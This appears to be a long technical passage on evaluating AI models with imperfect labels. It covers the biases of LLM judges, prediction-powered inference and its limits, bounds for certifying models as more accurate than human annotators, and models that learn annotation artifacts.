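A judge raises a model's score when it passes wrong answers and lowers it when it rejects right ones. Suppose a model is 85% accurate, and the judge passes 92% of its right answers and rejects 50% of its wrong ones. The judge wrongly passes 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects 6.8%, so it puts the model's accuracy at 85.7%, which is only 0.7 points too high.

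That near-perfect result is a coincidence. With the same rate of each kind of mistake, the judge would report 75.2% for a model with 60% accuracy and 89.9% for one with 95% accuracy. In practice, the error rates also change from one model to the next. Dorner and colleagues cite studies in which language models favoured their own answers, and preferred longer answers and answers with lists regardless of quality.

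A judge's rate of agreement with experts, which developers often report in its defense, only limits how biased its scores can be. If the judge agrees with the oracle on a share r of items, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% and the judge agrees with the oracle on 90% of its answers. The judge would score the model at 95% if all its mistakes were wrong answers that it passed, and at 75% if they were all right answers that it rejected. With 90% agreement on each model, the judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than 20 points. The best models often differ by a point or two, so guaranteeing their ranking would require agreement above 99% for every model.

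A weaker judge can exactly reverse the ranking of better models. Suppose the judge answers a set of yes/no questions with 80% accuracy, and the evaluator uses its answers as the answer key. Model A is right wherever the judge is right and on another 5% of items, so its true accuracy is 85%. Model B is right wherever the judge is right and on another 10%, so its true accuracy is 90%. Each model differs from the judge only where it corrects a mistake, so A scores 95%, B scores 90%, and the oracle would score 80%. This example makes the extreme assumption that the better models are right wherever the judge is right. But Mania and Sra observed in 2020 that when one real classifier is more accurate than another, it is right on most of the items the other gets right, plus some others.

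Dorner and colleagues illustrated the reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, marked Claude Sonnet and hypothetical better versions of it, made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, marked the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. It changed their order a great deal but didn't reverse it. Much stronger judges are now available, but the models that people most want to evaluate have improved too, and a new model may still be better than any available judge.

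The pattern of a judge's mistakes can matter more than their number. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It ranked the MMLU models almost perfectly, because its mistakes didn't favour any model.

### Measuring the bias and removing it

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2023, uses a few oracle labels to estimate the judge's bias and then removes it from a large number of judgments:

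1. Choose n items at random, and get both an oracle label and a judge's verdict for each.
2. Have the judge mark N other items of the same kind, where N is much larger than n.
3. Average the judge's scores on the N items.
4. Add the average gap between the oracle's score and the judge's score on the n items.

Suppose the oracle finds that the model answered 166 of 200 items correctly, or 83%, while the judge passes 168 of the same 200, or 84%. On 10,000 other items, the judge passes 85.7%. The estimate of the model's accuracy is 85.7% + (83% − 84%) = 84.7%.

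This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the true accuracy on average if the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times. The judge's average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its bias cancels, however large it is. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise instead. Its variance is

variance = (variance of the judge's score) / N + (variance of the gap between judge and oracle) / n.

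With 10,000 judgments, the first term is tiny. The variance of the gap is about 0.143, because the judge and the oracle disagree on 14.3% of items. The oracle's scores have a lower variance, 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The corrected estimate is therefore less precise than the plain average of the 200 oracle labels, and about as precise as an average of 175.

A weight λ on the judge's scores fixes this:

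estimate = oracle's average on the n items + λ × (judge's average on the N items − judge's average on the n items).

The part in brackets shows whether the n items were easier or harder than usual, as far as the judge can tell. With λ = 1, this is the same estimate as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The value that makes the estimate most precise is

λ = (covariance of the judge's and oracle's scores) / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's scores).

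In the example, the covariance is 0.782 − 0.85 × 0.857 = 0.0536, where 0.782 is the share of items that both the oracle and the judge mark as right. The variance of the judge's scores is 0.857 × 0.143 = 0.1226, so λ is about 0.43. The judge passed 84% of the 200 items and 85.7% of the others, which suggests that the 200 were slightly harder than the others. The estimate therefore rises from 83% to 83% + 0.43 × 1.7%, or 83.7%.

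If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the oracle's, the variance with the best weight is

variance = (variance of the oracle's scores / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)).

Here ρ² is 0.0536² / (0.1275 × 0.1226), or about 0.18. The judge therefore reduces the variance by 18%, which makes the 200 oracle labels as useful as 244 and narrows the 95% interval from ±4.9 points to ±4.5. More judgments would barely help, because even an unlimited number would make the 200 labels only as useful as 245.

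With the best weight, adding a judge never makes the estimate less precise than one made from the labels alone. In practice, the evaluator must estimate the weight from the same few labels, so this guarantee holds only approximately. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend at least 50 labels for the usual confidence intervals and a resampling method when there are fewer.

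### Why a judge can save at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than the weighted estimate with the same data. The proof covers yes/no scores on randomly chosen items, and assumes that the method doesn't model which items the judge is more likely to get wrong. The gain is therefore at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), however many judgments the evaluator collects.

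Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the oracle at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates is right. Adding the judge's labels to 200 oracle labels then gives an estimate no more precise than 400 oracle labels alone would give. On a yes/no task, the judge's agreement with the oracle equals its accuracy, so the second condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

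One version of the proof starts by replacing each verdict with the probability c that an answer with that verdict is right. In the example, c is 0.782 / 0.857, or 91%, for answers the judge passes and 48% for answers it rejects. Given the verdict, whether the answer is right has variance c × (1 − c). Someone who guessed "right" with probability c would be wrong with probability 2 × c × (1 − c), which is twice that variance.

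The variance the judge leaves unexplained is therefore half its error rate, measured this way. If the judge errs at least as often as the model, whose error rate is 1 − b, the unexplained variance is at least (1 − b) / 2. The total variance of the oracle's scores is b × (1 − b), so the unexplained share is at least 1 / (2b), which is never less than half. Dorner and colleagues also show that a yes/no judge meeting the theorem's condition errs at least as often as the model after its verdicts are converted to probabilities.

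The limit of two applies only when the model is nearly perfect. For a model with 85% accuracy, the same calculation limits the gain to 2 × 0.85, or 1.7. Intuitively, a good model makes few mistakes, and the judge has to find them. If the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, many of the answers it rejects will be right.

The judge in the example narrowly fails the theorem's condition, because it agrees with the oracle on 85.7% of items and the model is right on 85%. A more general version covers judges that are somewhat better than the model. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, the gain is at most 2/ε. Here ε is 0.143 / 0.15 ≈ 0.95, so the gain is at most about 2.1. The actual gain of 1.22 is much lower, because this judge misses half of the wrong answers.

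A judge can agree with the oracle on most items and still provide no gain. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the oracle on 90.5% of items and has no bias, but its judgments are worthless because they are uncorrelated with the oracle's. The evaluator can't rely on the judge being unbiased either, because only oracle labels can show that it is.

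### How much judges save in practice

In their MMLU experiments, Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest gain each judge could give for each model. The gain stayed below two except when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The gain from GPT-4 was below two even when it judged Llama 3 70B, a less accurate model. For many pairs of judge and model, the gain was far below two.

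They found the same on MT-Bench, a test in which experts choose the better of two chatbot replies. With GPT-4 as the judge and the experts' majority vote as the oracle, the gain was below two for all six models, though close to two for some.

These experiments used yes/no verdicts, which discard the judge's uncertainty. When Dorner and colleagues instead used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, every gain rose. The gain was still below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge, but slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate.

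Splitting the test by subject didn't remove the limit either, although a judge that is weaker than a model overall can still be better in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, the gain stayed below two in all 57 subjects. The gain was above two for six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and for one subject when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4.

Larger savings require a judge that is much more accurate than the model. This can happen when the model is weak, when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model could in principle give a tenfold gain. But the correlation has to be very high:

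| Correlation between judge and oracle | Largest possible gain | Value of 200 oracle labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (the judge in the example) | 1.2 | 245 |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 313 |
| 0.71 | 2.0 | 400 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 1,053 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 2,051 |

Martinon and colleagues tested a more recent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations in which an AI agent may have done something unsafe. Experts had labeled 52.5% of the conversations unsafe, but the judge flagged 65.5%, a bias of 13 percentage points. The judge's labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' labels. Combining 100 expert labels with the judge's labels through the weighted correction gave an estimate as precise as one from 143 expert labels alone.

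Two other versions raised this to 148 and 157 by choosing which conversations to label based on the judge's uncertainty or the type of application. Part of that increase may come from choosing conversations better, which would help even without a judge. Martinon and colleagues work for the company that makes the software they tested, but the gain matches what the variance formula predicts.

The theorem's limit of two doesn't apply to R-Judge. The correlation and the two averages imply that the judge agreed with the experts on about 79% of conversations, well above the 52.5% that were unsafe. The gain was still small because a correlation of 0.59 allows a gain of at most 1.5.

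In a simulation by Martinon and colleagues, 1,000 judgments from a judge with a correlation of 0.9 made 500 oracle labels worth about 1,100, a 2.2-fold gain. The variance formula implies that an unlimited number of judgments would have made the 500 labels worth more than 2,600.

### Using the judge's error rates

An older approach, which the literature calls the Rogan-Gladen correction, works backwards from the judge's error rates. The judge passes a share p of right answers and 1 − q of wrong ones, so the model's accuracy must be

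b = (share of answers the judge passes − (1 − q)) / (p + q − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.857 − 0.50) / 0.42, or 85%. The first section's formula for recovering a model's accuracy from its score against noisy labels is the special case where the two error rates are equal.

But the evaluator rarely knows p and q. Only about 30 of the 200 labelled answers will be wrong, so the evaluator can estimate the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers to within about ±18 points. Estimating both rates from the labels and putting them into the formula gives an interval of about ±10.6 points, more than twice as wide as the interval from the labels alone. Maximum likelihood is a better method. It finds the accuracy and the two error rates that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. With enough data, it is exactly as precise as the weighted correction.

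Exact knowledge of the error rates would change the result completely. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that the gain would then be

gain = 1 + (N / n) × ρ².

This has no upper limit, because every further judgment adds information.

| Method, with 200 oracle labels | 95% interval | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ± 4.9 points | 200 |
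| Judge with unweighted correction | ± 5.3 points | 175 |
| Judge with weighted correction | ± 4.5 points | 244 |
| Formula with error rates estimated from the labels | ± 10.6 points | 44 |
| Labels and judge, with error rates known exactly | ± 1.6 points | about 2,000 |

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the last method because that method assumes the evaluator already knows how often the judge is wrong about this particular model. Dorner and colleagues' theorem applies when the evaluator has to learn this from the labels.

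The assumption is risky, because even a small mistake in an error rate causes a bias that more judgments won't remove. If the evaluator believes that the judge passes 90% of right answers, when it really passes 92%, the formula gives (0.857 − 0.50) / 0.40, or 89.3%. That estimate is four points too high, far outside the interval of ±1.6 points. A two-point mistake in the pass rate for wrong answers would move the estimate by less than one point, because the model gives few wrong answers. Shen and colleagues make the general point that when failures are rare, it matters most to know accurately how often the judge rejects good answers.

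A judge's error rates on one model are a poor estimate of its error rates on another. A better model may make subtler mistakes that the judge is less likely to detect, or the same mistakes the judge would make. Shen and colleagues instead use the oracle labels for the model under evaluation to set a plausible range for each error rate, then find the most likely accuracy within those ranges. This adds a small bias to the estimate but lowers its variance.

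It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as weighted correction, roughly the same reduction as from 10% more labels. A version that first grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, equivalent to having about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

In one of these tests, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether replies from Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, were unsafe. The results therefore don't show that the method would do as well with a judge no better than the model it judges. The theorem about unbiased methods doesn't strictly cover this method, but ranges derived from the same labels add no outside knowledge and can't produce the tenfold gain that exact error rates would. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover using the same labels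 twice.

### Several judges, related tasks and better metrics

Evaluators can also combine several judges, which helps most if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of two judges has a correlation of 0.6 with the oracle. Using one judge limits the gain to 1.56. The best combination of both raises that limit to 1.92 if their scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, but only to 1.61 if that correlation is 0.9, because the second judge then mostly repeats the first.

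Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how to divide a budget among judges with different prices. Their method estimates how the judges' and oracle's scores vary together, then chooses which judges to use, how often, and how much weight to give them. They prove that if these relationships are known exactly, no method has a lower worst-case error for the same budget. In practice, they estimated the relationships from 250 fully labelled items.

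In one experiment, they estimated how often people preferred Claude 2.1's replies to GPT-4's, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Among the simple approaches, using Flash alone was best on a small budget and using both judges was best on a large one. Pro alone was never the best choice, because it cost more and its correlation with people's preferences was no higher. The new method had a lower error than all the simpler ones at every budget, in this experiment and two others. In one of the others, the "oracle" was a majority vote of five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, not by people.

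A second experiment tested whether longer reasoning makes a judge less biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical proofs after writing 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. As it wrote more, its verdicts correlated better with the correct ones, but its bias did not generally shrink. More reasoning can therefore reduce the number of oracle labels needed, but it does not make the raw scores safe to use.

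Using several judges doesn't by itself remove the factor-of-two limit, because the version of the theorem for judges that give probabilities also covers a probability calculated from several verdicts. The limit disappears only if the combined judge makes fewer mistakes than the model.

Another approach uses labels from related tasks. An evaluator might have thousands of labels in total but only 20 for each of several hundred questions about a model's behaviour. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use labels from the other tasks to learn how the judge's scores relate to the oracle's, and convert the judge's scores for each task accordingly. They then correct the result with the task's own labels, which keeps the estimate valid even if the other tasks are misleading.

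Replacing each judge score with the share of answers at that score that are right helps only if the relationship between the two is not a straight line. Stretching or shifting the judge's scores doesn't change their correlation with the oracle's labels, and the weight λ already makes such adjustments. Suppose a judge gives scores of 0, 5 and 10 equally often, and the answers are right 40%, 90% and 90% of the time. Answers scored 5 and 10 are equally likely to be right, but their raw scores differ. Replacing the scores with 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 removes that difference and raises the value of 200 oracle labels from 254 to 279. If a judge only passes or rejects answers, replacing its scores doesn't help, because any two points lie on a straight line.

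Emmenegger and colleagues applied the method to data from the 2024 American presidential election to test whether chatbots changed the substance of their answers when told about a user's background or politics. The judge was GPT-5 mini, and the oracle score was the average rating from a group of human annotators. The confidence intervals narrowed substantially when each task had few labels. The limit of two still applies, because the theorem already covers the best possible conversion of the judge's scores. The added assumption that the tasks share a relationship between judge and oracle only helps an evaluator get closer to that limit with few labels.

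Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose choosing the automatic metric that saves the most human labels in comparisons between systems. For each pair of systems, they compute the difference in human score and the difference in metric score on each item, then square the correlation between these differences. The saving ratio is the average of this value over all pairs. A ratio of 0.4 means that the metric saves about 40% of the human labels, which is a gain of 1 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.67, and a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a gain of two.

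Using differences matters because a metric can correlate well with human scores without helping to decide which of two systems translated a given sentence better. If people and the metric both give low scores to translations of long sentences, their scores will correlate for every translation system. Subtracting one system's score from the other's largely removes this effect of sentence length. A metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher would still be useful, since the correction can give it a negative weight.

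Gao and colleagues tested the ratio on six data sets from an annual machine translation competition. The ratio distinguished between metrics more clearly than existing measures of how well a metric ranks whole systems, and its rankings of the metrics were more stable. In resampling experiments, it correlated strongly with the number of labels saved.

However, the ratio is unreliable when it is estimated from few labels. With 20 labelled items, a useless metric would have an expected ratio of about 5%, and the best of many useless metrics would have a higher one. The theorem of Dorner and colleagues concerns a single model's yes/no score, so it doesn't directly limit comparisons between graded translations. But even a well-chosen metric needs a correlation above 0.71 with the differences in human scores to save more than half the labels in such a comparison.

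## Bounding human and model accuracy from agreement alone

All the corrections in the previous section need at least a few oracle labels. Often an evaluator has none, only several people's labels for each item and the model's answers. Xu and colleagues showed that these can be enough to establish that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. They calculate an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy from the agreement between annotators, and a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its agreement with the majority. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator, even though neither accuracy is known. The argument depends on two assumptions about how people and models make mistakes, and one of them is risky for models trained on human labels.

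### An upper bound for the average annotator

Each item has only one correct answer, so two annotators agree whenever both are right. If each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on at least 81% of items. If they agree on only 60%, they can't both be that accurate. This bound limits the annotators' accuracy, whereas the supposed ceiling discussed in the first section was on the model's.

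To turn this into a bound, take two annotators with accuracies a and b. They agree whenever both are right, and sometimes also when they make the same mistake, so

agreement ≥ share of items on which both are right.

Xu and colleagues assume that annotators' correct answers are positively correlated or independent, so learning that one annotator got an item right never makes it less likely that another did. The share of items that two annotators both get right is therefore at least a × b, the product of their accuracies. Their agreement rate is also at least a × b, because they agree whenever both are right.

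An annotator also agrees with himself on every item, and 100% is certainly at least a × a. With K annotators, there are K × K pairs if each annotator is also paired with himself. The average of a × b over all these pairs is exactly the square of the average accuracy. Therefore

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all K × K pairs).

This is the strict bound. It is loose when there are few annotators, because the self-pairs count as perfect agreement and make up 1/K of the total. Xu and colleagues therefore also use an approximate bound that leaves them out:

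average accuracy ≲ √(average agreement over pairs of different annotators).

The two bounds converge as the number of annotators grows. For the three annotators from the first section, who are each right 80% of the time with independent errors, pairwise agreement is 68%. The approximate bound is √0.68, or 82.5%. The strict bound counts three of the nine pairs as 100% and six as 68%. The average is 78.7%, and its square root is 88.7%. Both upper bounds are above the true 80%.

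Unlike the approximate bound, the strict bound does not need the assumption about how annotators' errors are correlated. Let f be the share of annotators who are right about an item. If we pick two annotators at random, allowing the same one twice, both are right with probability f², so agreement on that item is at least f². The average of f over all items is the average accuracy, and the average of f² is at least the square of that. The strict bound therefore holds for any group of annotators, provided each item has one correct answer.

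### A lower bound for the model

The lower bound is the model's agreement with the annotators' aggregated label, which is the accuracy that most benchmarks already report. To see when this understates the model's true accuracy, split both quantities into two parts:

agreement = (both right) + (model repeats the majority's mistake)
accuracy = (both right) + (model right, majority wrong).

The first part is the same in both, so accuracy is at least as high as agreement if, on the items the majority gets wrong, the model is correct at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake. This condition is the second assumption. On a yes/no task, it means the model must be right on at least half of those items.

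Xu and colleagues call this assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. When the majority is wrong, a model that guesses at random among three answers is as likely to pick the correct answer as the majority's. The assumption also holds for any model that does better than guessing and whose errors are unrelated to the annotators'. The 85% model from the first section meets these conditions and scores 77.7% against the majority of three annotators. A model with an oracle accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.896 + 0.05 × 0.104, or 85.6%. The lower bound is correct in both cases, but it is about seven points below the first model's oracle accuracy and nine points below the second's.

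The same proof works for references other than a majority vote, including a single annotator's labels. But a more accurate reference gives a higher lower bound, so it is better to combine as many labels as possible.

### Certifying a model

The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the annotators' upper bound from their agreement on N items.
2. Calculate the model's lower bound from its agreement with the aggregated label on those items.
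3. Check whether the model's bound is higher.
4. If it is, calculate how confident one can be that the lead isn't an accident of which items were in the test.

In the example, the 85% model fails at the third step because 77.7% is below both annotators' bounds. The model is five points better than the average annotator, but the method can't show it. The 95% model scores 85.6%, which is above the approximate bound of 82.5% but below the strict bound of 88.7%.

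The main remedy is more annotators. Their majority becomes more accurate, which raises the model's score, and the strict bound falls towards the approximate one. For annotators who are each 80% accurate with independent errors on a yes/no task, a model needs the following accuracy to pass:

| Annotators | Accuracy of their majority | To pass the approximate bound | To pass the strict bound |
|---|---|---|---|
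| 3 | 89.6% | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 91.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 83.8% | 86.0% |

With nine annotators, the 85% model scores 83.6% and passes the approximate bound. A model may therefore fail certification only because the evaluator had too few annotators, so failure is very weak evidence that the model is no better than people.

The fourth step uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. If N independent observations all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is too high by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²), and the same limit applies to averages that are too low. Let L be the model's score and U the annotators' upper bound. The evaluator divides the lead between an allowance t₁ for error in the annotators' agreement and an allowance t₂ for error in the model's score, so that

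L − t₂ = √(U² + t₁).

The confidence score is then

confidence = 1 − exp(−2N × t₁²) − exp(−2N × t₂²).

Xu and colleagues offer two ways to choose the allowances. The simpler one sets t₁ to half the lead, (L − U) / 2, and the other searches for the split that gives the highest confidence.

For the 95% model, L is 0.856 and U is 0.825, so the simple method gives t₁ = 0.016 and t₂ = 0.022. With 1,000 test items, the two exponential terms are 0.60 and 0.37, so the confidence is about 0.02. With 10,000 items, it is 0.99. Searching for the best division raises the two confidences to about 0.15 and 0.999.

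The confidence is closer to one minus a p-value than to the probability that the model is superhuman, so a confidence of 0.02 doesn't mean the model has a 2% chance of being better than the annotators. It can be this low even when the evidence is strong, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any distribution of scores and so allows for much more random error than there usually is. An ordinary calculation for the same 1,000 items puts the model's lead at about 2.8 standard errors, which most researchers would find convincing. Even a high confidence accounts only for chance in which items were in the test. If one of the assumptions is false, collecting more items will raise the confidence in a wrong conclusion.

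### Tests on images with known answers

Xu and colleagues tested the method on the images of coloured shapes from the first section, using ten workers' labels for 100 images in each task. For each task, they trained two versions of YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in images, and counted the objects each found. They trained the strong version on 512 generated images and the weak one on 128.

The annotators' upper bounds were always above their true average accuracy. The models' lower bounds were generally below their true accuracy and moved closer to it as more annotators voted. The strong model's lower bound exceeded both upper bounds with more than four annotators on the colour task and more than six on the shape task. The weak model was only slightly better than people at colours, and even with more than seven annotators, its lower bound was about level with the approximate upper bound.

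The upper bound is tighter for some tasks than for others. Xu and colleagues report an average kappa between pairs of annotators of 0.60 for colours and 0.24 for shapes. If the workers chose each answer about equally often, they agreed on roughly 74% of the colour images and 39% of the shape images. The approximate bounds would then be about 86% and 63%, compared with true average accuracies of 83.6% and 54.2%. The shape bound is further from the truth partly because workers made the same mistake more often on shapes, and the method counts shared mistakes the same way as agreement on the right answer.

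Both assumptions held in the experiment. As the first section reported, an annotator was slightly more likely to be right when a colleague was. To check the second assumption, the researchers looked at the images on which the majority vote was wrong:

| Model | Right when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|
| Colours, weak model | 100% |
| Colours, strong model | 100% |
| Shapes, weak model | 57.9% |
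| Shapes, strong model | 89.5% |

This test was stricter than the theory requires. With five shapes to choose from, a model can be wrong without repeating the majority's mistake. The theory only requires it to be right more often than it repeats that mistake, but Xu and colleagues counted every wrong answer against it.

But the test uses very few images. The two percentages for shapes are consistent with 11 and 17 correct answers out of 19. With 11 out of 19, the weak model's true rate could be from about a third to four-fifths. Ten workers who are each right 83.6% of the time will seldom produce a wrong majority, so the 100% for colours probably comes from only a few images.

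A more serious limitation is that the models were trained on the program's correct answers, not on the workers' labels, so they could not pick up human mistakes. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about most real classifiers, which learn from labels written by the same kinds of people who label the test set.

### Results for language models

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published scores from 2015 to 2020 on two well-known tests of language understanding, neither of which has an oracle. SST-2, part of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 1,821 test sentences, each with three human labels of positive or negative. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus from the first section, has 10,000 test pairs with five labels each. Its annotators decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

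Four models passed the approximate bound:

| Model | Test | Score | Approximate bound | Strict bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SST-2 | 94.9% | 93.9% | 96.0% | Below 0 |
| StructBERT | SST-2 | 97.1% | 93.9% | 96.0% | 0.47 to 0.62 |
| GPT (2018) | SNLI | 89.9% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| SemBERT | SNLI | 91.9% | 87.9% | 90.4% | Above 0.999 |

The lower confidence in each range comes from the simple division of the lead, and the higher one from the best division. A confidence below zero means the two error terms add up to more than one, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

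The paper's abstract says that a number of models "have already achieved superhuman performance with high probability". The paper's own confidence scores support this for SemBERT and arguably for GPT, both on the same test, but not for either model tested on SST-2. StructBERT led the approximate bound there by three points, which was too little for high confidence on a test of 1,821 sentences. On a five-category version of the sentiment test, the best model scored 59.1%, well below the approximate bound of 66.0%.

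All the confidence scores use the approximate bound. If we repeat the calculation with the strict bound, SemBERT's confidence falls to between about 0.6 and 0.7, and StructBERT's is below zero however we divide the lead. The claim for SemBERT therefore depends on whether the approximate bound is reliable with five annotators.

### When the approximate bound is too low

The approximate bound can fail when annotators differ greatly in skill. Suppose three annotators are right on 100%, 100% and 40% of items, for an average accuracy of 80%. Only the third makes mistakes, so no two annotators ever make the same one. The first two always agree, and the third agrees with each of them on 40% of items, so average pairwise agreement is 60%. The approximate bound is √0.6, or 77.5%, which is below the true average accuracy. An evaluator using this bound could certify a model with 78% accuracy as better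 than annotators who average 80%. The strict bound for the same group is 85.6%, which is above the true average.

The assumption about correlation isn't to blame, because these annotators' correct answers are independent. The trouble comes from leaving out the self-pairs. If errors are independent, the average of a × b over pairs of different annotators is

(average accuracy)² − (variance of their accuracies) / (K − 1).

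Here the variance is 0.08 and K is 3, so the result is 0.64 − 0.04, or 0.60. The approximate bound holds if agreement on shared mistakes makes up for this shortfall, and it usually will. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on a yes/no task, the shortfall is 0.003, while shared mistakes add about 0.037 to the agreement. The bound is then 82.1%, above the average accuracy of 80%. With ten annotators whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the shortfall is about 0.001.

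The other danger is negatively correlated errors. If two doctors are each right 80% of the time, but one errs only on heart cases and the other only on lung cases, they agree on 60% of patients and the approximate bound is again 77.5%, below their true accuracy. Specialists who divide a field between them are more likely to show this pattern than crowd workers, who mostly find the same items hard. Xu and colleagues say the assumptions may also fail when annotators collude. However, annotators who copy each other agree more, which raises the upper bound, making it less useful but still true.

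In SNLI, a large pool of workers supplied the five labels for each pair, so the first labels on any two pairs usually come from different people. Differences in individual skill therefore largely average out across the five columns of labels, and the approximate bound is probably sound. The certificate for SemBERT is more vulnerable to a failure of the lower bound.

### Models that repeat their labellers' mistakes

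Suppose a panel's majority is right on 90% of items in a yes/no task. A model trained on similar labels is right on 97% of those items, but on only 20% of the items that the panel gets wrong. The model agrees with the panel when both are right (0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), so their agreement is 95.3%. The model's oracle accuracy is 0.873 + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.893, or 89.3%, which is six points below the agreement rate that was supposed to be its lower bound.

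This can produce a false certificate, but it doesn't always, because the average annotator may be much less accurate than the panel. Suppose the panel is very large, and each member is right 97% of the time on the first 90% of items and 40% of the time on the other 10%, which invite a common misunderstanding. The average annotator is right on 91.3% of items. Pairs of annotators agree on 90.0% of items, so both versions of the upper bound are about 94.8%. The model's 95.3% exceeds both, although the model is two points less accurate than the average annotator. With a large enough test set, the confidence score would approach 1.

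On the difficult items in this example, 60% of annotators choose the wrong answer, but the model chooses it 80% of the time. A model can easily develop this tendency to favor the majority answer. In the simulations by Richie and colleagues, models outperformed annotators by always giving the more likely answer, which removes random error. If that answer is wrong, always giving it makes a common mistake more consistent.

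Models have plenty of opportunity to learn labellers' habits from SNLI. To create the dataset, workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to guess the label from the worker's sentence without the caption. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

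The workers had used shortcuts. They often wrote a contradiction by adding "nobody" or "no", and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose, such as saying that a woman sells bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". For true sentences, they used vaguer words, such as "animal" instead of "dog". Some of these habits could have come from the single example in the instructions, which used "animals" and "outdoors". Models given both sentences relied on the same clues. Of the three models Gururangan and colleagues tested, the best scored 93.4% on pairs that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest.

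Newer data sets have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a stronger classifier, BERT, reached 72% on SNLI without seeing the caption and 88% on sentences written by GPT-4, so using a language model to write the test doesn't remove the clues.

These clues, called annotation artifacts, give mistakes a way to spread to models. The label that the sentence's writer intended is one of the five votes, and a model that recognises the writer's habits can predict that vote even when the sentence doesn't fit the label. This doesn't prove that models repeat mistakes. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, an artifact doesn't make any particular label wrong. A sentence with "nobody" in it, for example, usually is a contradiction.

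### A test with a hundred new annotators

To find out whether models repeat mistakes, we need better labels for the items whose old labels are doubtful. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, a similar test with more varied texts. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the old label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. One pair had a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones, followed by the sentence "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators had said that the sentence follows from the description, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that it doesn't.

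Nie and colleagues then scored nine models that had learned from the original SNLI and MNLI training labels. If the new majorities are correct, the lower bound's assumption requires each model to match the new labels at least as often as the old ones. All nine models did so on SNLI, but on MNLI they all matched the new labels less often than the old ones.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) later ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Inference* with six large language models. They had not specially trained the models on these data sets, but gave each one a few examples in the prompt. Five of the six matched the new MNLI labels better than the old ones.

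| Model | Trained on the original labels? | SNLI, old / new labels | MNLI, old / new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 74.9% / 78.7% | 67.4% / 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 64.6% / 67.3% | 64.0% / 69.7% |

The difference in each cell comes only from the pairs whose label changed. On those MNLI pairs, RoBERTa-large gave the old answer about 12 percentage points more often than the new one, while Llama gave the new answer about 18 points more often. Most likely, RoBERTa-large had learned something specific to the original labels, which could be a set of mistakes or a different convention about how strictly to read the sentences. The two models also differ in many other ways.

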